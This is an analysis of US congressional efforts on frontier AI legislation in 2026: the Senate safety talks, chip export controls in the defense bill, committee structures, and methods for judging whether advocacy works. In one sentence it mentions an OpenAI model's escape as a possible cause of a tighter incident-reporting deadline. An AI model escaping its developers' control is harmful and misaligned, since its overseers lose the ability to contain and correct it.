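On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Later that day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards for developers, who would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days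 before release and report most incidents within 30 days.

Cruz's objection ended the attempt to pass Warner's AI safety bill quickly. The bill was so new that it had no number, and no committee had amended it. Around the same time, the Senate passed two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the IRS (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), so quick passage was still possible for bills that threatened no one's interests.

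Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord that same day. Senators who wanted to wait could then also argue that the companies had just promised to police themselves.

### What each side said was in the way

The table summarizes the explanations lawmakers gave in September, drawn mainly from Rozen, Stan and two Roll Call articles, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

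| Who | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Cruz | The parties had not agreed on his bill. Warner's would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and Congress also had to address differing state laws |
| Klobuchar | Developers must work with government experts to verify and test models |
| Cantwell | The country needs strong federal standards and independent testing, and a weak federal law must not override state laws |
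| Warner and Brian Schatz | Congress should deal with safety first, and companies will not regulate themselves adequately |
| John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican | The Senate had little time and other priorities |
| Johnson | Companies can police themselves, and heavy rules would help China |
| Trump | Existing powers are enough |

Most of these senators accepted some federal role, so the harder questions were who would test the models, who could block one, and what would happen to state laws. Cruz wanted "independent judges" involved, while Warner's bill relied on an expert board. Judges would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but they know much less about AI and usually act more slowly.

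Cruz also said that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". That was a fair criticism of asking the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill in one afternoon. But his own draft was also secret, though companies and advocacy groups had seen it. Publishing a discussion draft would have let other senators judge both proposals.

When he complained about the lack of bipartisan agreement, he didn't mention that as chair he could have scheduled a markup without Klobuchar's consent, since Republicans held the majority on the committee. He chose to wait, and had a good reason to, because a bill advanced that way would have had little chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate.

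Companies also disagreed. Gold and Wu reported that Anthropic, like many Democrats and AI safety groups, feared the talks OpenAI supported would let the industry police itself. By late October the news service Newsquawk, relaying Punchbowl, reported in a headline that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, and attributed the delay to disagreements with Anthropic. That account came from unnamed sources, who may have preferred to blame a company for a dispute among senators.

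Cruz said any markup would now have to happen during the lame duck. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, also wanted Congress to take up AI then, or sooner if a catastrophe occurred. The election gave Democrats less reason to accept limits on state laws in December, because they had won both chambers and could expect better terms in January. Republicans had more reason to settle, but Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI companies.

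### The defense bill

Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes a version of the annual defense authorization bill, and the committees' leaders negotiate a final text with party leaders. Both chambers then usually vote on it without further amendments. Outside groups therefore have to get provisions added or removed before the leaders release that text.

The chair of the committee responsible for a provision's subject normally has to approve it too. In late 2024, senators hoped to attach several AI bills to must-pass legislation, including one that would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. That bill had industry support and backers in both parties. Axios (2024) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, and a few other Republicans kept such bills out. Cruz regarded them as an extension of the Biden administration's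 approach to regulation.

Chip export controls failed by this route in 2025 and nearly succeeded in 2026. The Senate passed a 2025 defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, the chip bill that had divided Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the act removed in the final negotiations, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

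A year later, Nvidia was in a much weaker position. Prosecutors were investigating one of its customers, Megaspeed, over chip smuggling to China. On December 3, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in public. The same day, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval they needed.

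On December 8, House leaders released a defense bill of more than 4,000 pages that included new China chip restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) also describes a licensing requirement for remote access to AI chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad.

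As of December 9, the House had not voted on the controls but could do so that week. The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days. They would still need Senate approval and the president's signature.

The scandal gave members a reason to act, and the sponsors of the three bills could use the opportunity because the bills had been in progress for months. They also had to compromise. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version of the MATCH Act in the defense bill was weaker than the original but would still ban exports of several important tools.

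Frontier safety rules would be harder to attach to a defense bill than export controls, which fit the subject and mostly restrict sales to a rival country. Audits and incident reports impose duties on American developers, and neither article on the December text mentions such duties. Provisions do not have to relate directly to defense, since the text also contains aviation safety rules and a ban on Chinese cars, but those that do not need especially firm support from the leadership.

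The defense bill can also stall. In July the House passed its version by only 216 to 212, and Senate Democrats blocked theirs in protest at the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Either dispute could have sunk a small AI provision, so its sponsors should also keep a separate bill moving.

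### Who will handle AI in 2027

Ted Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan House select committee on AI, Solender reported. The House can create one by a simple majority, without the Senate or the president. A select committee could hold hearings, question company executives and build a staff that works only on AI. But most recent select committees could not send bills to the floor. The one on competition with China, created in 2023, can only investigate and make recommendations. Lieu's committee would have the same limit unless the House gave it power over legislation, and the standing committees would probably resist giving up any of their own.

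Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed joint committee on AI would be more powerful if it closely followed its 1946 model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to both. A similar committee could settle many House–Senate differences before either chamber voted. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and senators could filibuster the proposal. The atomic energy committee became so protective of the nuclear industry that critics accused it of promoting what it was supposed to oversee. Congress took away its power over legislation and abolished it in 1977. Giving one small group control of AI legislation would make lobbying easier for companies as well as for safety advocates.

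The standing committees already have experienced staff and the power to mark up bills. Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce, so her demands for independent testing and strong federal standards will matter much more than they did in September. Supporters of the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar approach will need her cooperation. In the House, Energy and Commerce and the Science committee will probably keep sharing jurisdiction over AI unless House leaders intervene.

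The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on November 19, has 26 members, seven of them Republicans. George Whitesides, one of its three co-chairs, wants it to help refine bills and bring them to the floor. The caucus also plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers soon after serious incidents. Whitesides told Politico that most other House groups focused on educating members or writing bills within one party.

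A sponsor could test a draft on the caucus's members from both parties before going to a committee chair. The caucus's seven Republicans may be especially useful, because their support would give Republican senators some political cover. But the caucus has competition even for this informal role. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam are starting an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, and the new caucus also wants to work on a federal framework.

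The House adopts its rules when a new Congress convenes and often creates or renews select committees within days. Groups with a view on Lieu's proposal should therefore contact Democratic leaders' staff in December, before the committees start competing for the new Congress's AI bills.

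## Telling whether advocacy is having an effect

By early December 2026, after a year of letters, briefings and redrafted bills, Congress had enacted none of the frontier AI bills. A group can learn little from that alone about whether to carry on in the new Congress, because nearly every AI bill in Congress fails. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested ways of predicting whether 99 AI bills, from Congress and other legislatures, had passed. With passed and failed bills weighted equally, a rule that considered only whether a bill was a U.S. federal one was 86 percent accurate, while a language model that read only the bills' text was 80 percent accurate. For the same reason, a lobbyist who opposed every AI bill in Congress could claim victory on nearly all of them without having affected any.

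### What a group can count

Activity, such as meetings, events and press coverage, is the easiest thing to count. It shows that a group is working and that people will talk to it. Intermediate results are steps that officials take, such as asking for bill text, accepting an edit, cosponsoring a bill or holding a hearing. An outcome is a law that Congress has enacted or an executive order that agencies have carried out.

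Green-Lowe's list of "outcomes" in the Center for AI Policy's funding appeal included the edits that three offices had accepted. These were intermediate results, since none of the bills passed.

Endorsements and early votes can make a campaign look successful even if its proposal later fails. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign that began in 1999 to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed repeal, nobody organized against it, and in May 2000 the House passed it with only two members opposed. Senate leaders had other priorities and put it off. Supporters tried to attach it to a spending bill, but the president vetoed that bill for other reasons, and by the next Congress the budget surplus was gone. Six years after the House vote, the government stopped collecting the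 tax on long-distance calls because it had lost in court.

Outcomes need checking too, even after an order is signed. Agencies missed three of the main deadlines in Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so its signing was not a finished victory for supporters of preemption.

### Experiments on legislators

A group can't easily learn from its own records whether its meetings work, because advocates tend to visit offices that are already interested. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators an advocate contacts or what the advocate tells them.

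*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others contained expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasized either technological competition or ethics.

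Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, so the two did about equally well. The choice between competition and ethics made no difference either. "Engagement" meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative, so if 100 offices would have responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story. The experiment can help someone write a first email, but it can't show whether engagement leads to legislation.

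*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in Congress. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group, wanted cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices to ask them to meet local members who had donated to political campaigns. It described these members as donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents to the other 127.

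The representative or a senior aide met the group in 12 of the 64 "donor" offices (18.8 percent) and 7 of the 127 "constituent" offices (5.5 percent). The chance of getting any meeting was similar, at 48 and 43 percent respectively. The number of senior meetings an organization gets may therefore reflect its members' money more than the strength of its arguments.

The study found no evidence that better access produced more cosponsors. Only nine representatives signed on during the study, the same share of each group, and that number is too small to rule out an effect. Several offices that cosponsored had never answered the request for a meeting, so crediting the campaign with all nine would have been unjustified.

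*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that calls from constituents changed votes in Michigan. In 2011 a coalition was promoting a bill to require public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and, if they agreed, connected them to their own legislator. Bergan and a colleague randomly assigned legislators to get about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls worked no better than 22.

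Lobbyists did worse in the four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which ran between 2016 and 2018. The first covered 81 legislators in a southern state and 16 bills on veterans. A well-connected volunteer advocate, himself a disabled veteran, briefed some legislators in person, and a staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave others the same information. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills without a briefing, 13.5 percent after the advocate's briefing and 26.7 percent after the staff member's.

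The researchers concluded that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but this experiment only weakly supports that. By chance, the staff member had briefed legislators more often on two bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staff member's advantage over no briefing fell to 4 points, which could easily be luck. An earlier experiment in the same legislature found an increase of about 5 points, so the conclusion may still be right.

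In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed research on education funding to legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support. No more than 3.4 percent of any group did, and the research made no detectable difference. Sending the same one-page brief to every office in Congress may also have little effect.

But the experiments tested lobbying where it is probably weakest. The bills' contents were largely settled when the lobbying took place, and the northern experiments left out party leaders. In one, the lobbyist would not leave contact with those leaders to chance, presumably because they mattered most. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence while a bill is being drafted, or with the few members who control its progress. The changes to the FRONTIER Act between June and July 2026 fit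 that suggestion. Method may matter too. In another experiment they cite, lobbying an aide over dinner changed the legislator's position, but lobbying in the capitol did not.

### From state capitols to Congress

The effect Bergan found would probably be smaller in Washington. He warns that bullying got little press coverage and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it, and he expects smaller effects on publicized, polarizing issues. Frontier AI is now such an issue, at least on preemption. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay in favor of contacting legislators, notes that the two randomized studies of constituent messages took place in Michigan and New Hampshire. Members of Congress represent far more people and receive more mail, so a few calls stand out less.

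Sending legislators more messages may not make them more responsive. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages had no effect on high-profile issues and a negative effect on low-profile ones. Email has made messages so easy to send that each extra one no longer shows much commitment. A total of 50,000 form emails measures only how active a campaign was.

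The AI experiment is harder to extend to Congress because two of its findings point in opposite directions. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, which suggests Congress would engage too. But legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. An email about AI could be news to its reader in 2021, but in December 2026 it competes with dozens of others.

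A group with enough contacts could run its own test by listing 200 similar offices, briefing a random half of them first, and comparing the two halves after three months. Cosponsorship would be a poor measure because it is rare. If 5 percent of offices would cosponsor without a briefing, a test of this size would reliably detect an effect only if the briefing raised that share to about 17 percent. Replies and requests for text are more common, so a smaller test can detect a change in them.

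### Money, allies and existing policy

Experiments cover short periods and single tactics. The best evidence on whole campaigns is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 randomly selected issues on which people were lobbying the federal government. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

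*Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of lecture slides by Baumgartner (2008), reports that the side that spent more on lobbying won only 52 percent of the contests he compared. Baumgartner offers two reasons why spending made so little difference. Rich and poor organizations often work on the same side, which tends to even out the two sides' resources. Existing policy also already reflects who had power in the past, so the wealthy have often won what they wanted before a new campaign begins. The side with more high-level allies in government won 78 percent of the time, though that figure covers only 23 issues.

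Other things equal, a side seeking change had a 24 percent chance of success within two years if the administration did not actively oppose it, and a 6 percent chance if it did. Trump said in September 2026 that existing powers over AI were enough, so even a very good campaign for a frontier AI law faced poor odds that autumn.

Policy had changed on 30 of the 98 issues after two years and on 40 after four. A donor who gave up on the unchanged issues after two years would have missed 10 of the 40 changes.

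None of this proves that lobbying money is wasted. If two sides spend equally and cancel each other out, either could lose by stopping. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) also cites research in which the political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of a few entrenched interest groups affected which policies the government adopted. Those groups can be influential even if total spending predicts little. The 98 issues date from 1999 to 2002, before there was significant lobbying on AI.

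AI groups should score their defensive and offensive campaigns separately, because changing policy is much harder than preserving it. The coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium was defending state laws already in force, while a group trying to pass a frontier AI bill has to change policy.

There is still little research on AI lobbying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material through public comments, though companies can also supply material in private meetings. The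 study did not measure how agencies used the comments.

Aides' accounts of public opinion are also unreliable. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior congressional aides in August 2016 about five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. The aides misjudged their constituents' views on all five. Those who had more contact with business and conservative groups were less accurate. In an experiment within the survey, aides treated letters from businesses as more representative of constituents' opinion than letters from constituents.

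Fewer than one in ten of the aides they approached took part, and AI was not among the issues. Still, an advocate who hears from an aide that voters back home don't care about AI should ask how the aide knows, and bring a poll of the district if one exists. It is a better sign when the office asks for the advocate's opinion first. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, found that congressional offices seek out the opinions of some stakeholders as well as recording the opinions they receive.

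### Tracing a change to its cause

To find out whether it changed a bill, a group should list every request it made, with the date and exact wording, then compare the next version of the bill with that list and mark each request as accepted, partly accepted or ignored. It should count the ignored requests too. For example, AVERI asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act did not include this.

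Dates rule out some claims of influence. A comment published on July 21 can't explain much in a bill introduced on July 23.

Being thanked by a member of Congress or cited by an agency is weaker evidence of influence than a change to the text. In a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, described by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, because a record of having considered them helps defend the rule in court. Members of Congress also have other reasons to thank a group, such as hoping for its endorsement.

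A close match between a request and the new text does not prove that the request caused the change, so the next step is to list other possible causes and what each would explain. The FRONTIER Act's deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in June to 72 hours in July. The escape of an OpenAI model that month could explain why the sponsors wanted faster reports, but not why they chose 72 hours. New York's law could explain that choice, because it already used the same deadline. A group that had only asked for "prompt" reporting could claim very little credit. A group that had proposed 72 hours in June, and had emails from an aide working through the details, would have a much better claim, though the sponsors might have copied New York without its help.

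Elections and party leaders can explain a policy change as much as incidents do. Suppose the Senate Commerce Committee approves a bill in 2027 that lets states go further than federal law, as several groups asked in their September letter. The approval alone would not show that the letter had an effect. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee, had already said that a weak federal law must not override state laws, and the election gave her party the majority. The groups would need more specific evidence, such as a definition that first appeared in their own comments.

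It also helps to know who else was lobbying on the bill. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, could study lobbying on individual bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin because those states record the positions that organizations take. Federal lobbying reports omit these positions, so a group has to piece them together from letters, press statements and interviews. The group should also ask the aide who handled the bill what the text would have said without its advocacy, and ask an opponent the same question, since an opponent has less reason to flatter it.

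### Signs that a campaign is failing

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, which a group should check before it changes course.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Many meetings, but no office asks for text | Aides are being polite | Whether the group asked for anything specific |
| Cosponsors from only one party | The bill can't reach 60 votes in the Senate | Whether the sponsor is holding back names to add members in pairs, one from each party |
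| Praise from a chair or party leader, but no committee date | Support that costs the speaker nothing | Whether the committee has any markups left that year |
| A revised bill with no new backers | The changes did not meet the objections that mattered | Whether other offices have had time to read it |
| Offices accept only corrections to wording | The group is a useful proofreader with no say over policy | Whether it has asked for larger changes |
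| Opponents don't bother to respond | They don't expect the bill to move | Whether they are objecting in private |

The FRONTIER Act gained no new backers between June and July 2026, but seven weeks is a short time to win anyone over. Still having no new backers by the following spring would be a stronger sign that advocacy wasn't working.

*How new issues become polarized* (Schiff, 2025) used a survey of 129 state legislators and several case studies to examine how AI policy, which at first seemed bipartisan, might become a party issue. With Democrats in the majority in both chambers in 2027, a sponsor could easily collect 100 Democratic cosponsors in the House without getting any closer to the Republican votes a bill needs in the Senate. The number of Republican cosponsors will be more informative than the total.

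A group can guard against wishful thinking by deciding before the Congress begins what would count as progress. For example, it might want two new offices to have asked for bill text, one Republican on the Commerce Committee to have cosponsored the bill, and the chair's staff to have discussed a markup date by the end of June 2027. If none of that has happened, it should first try a narrower request, a different messenger or another committee. The lack of a law by June would not be a reason to quit, since many successful campaigns in the study of 98 issues took more than two years.
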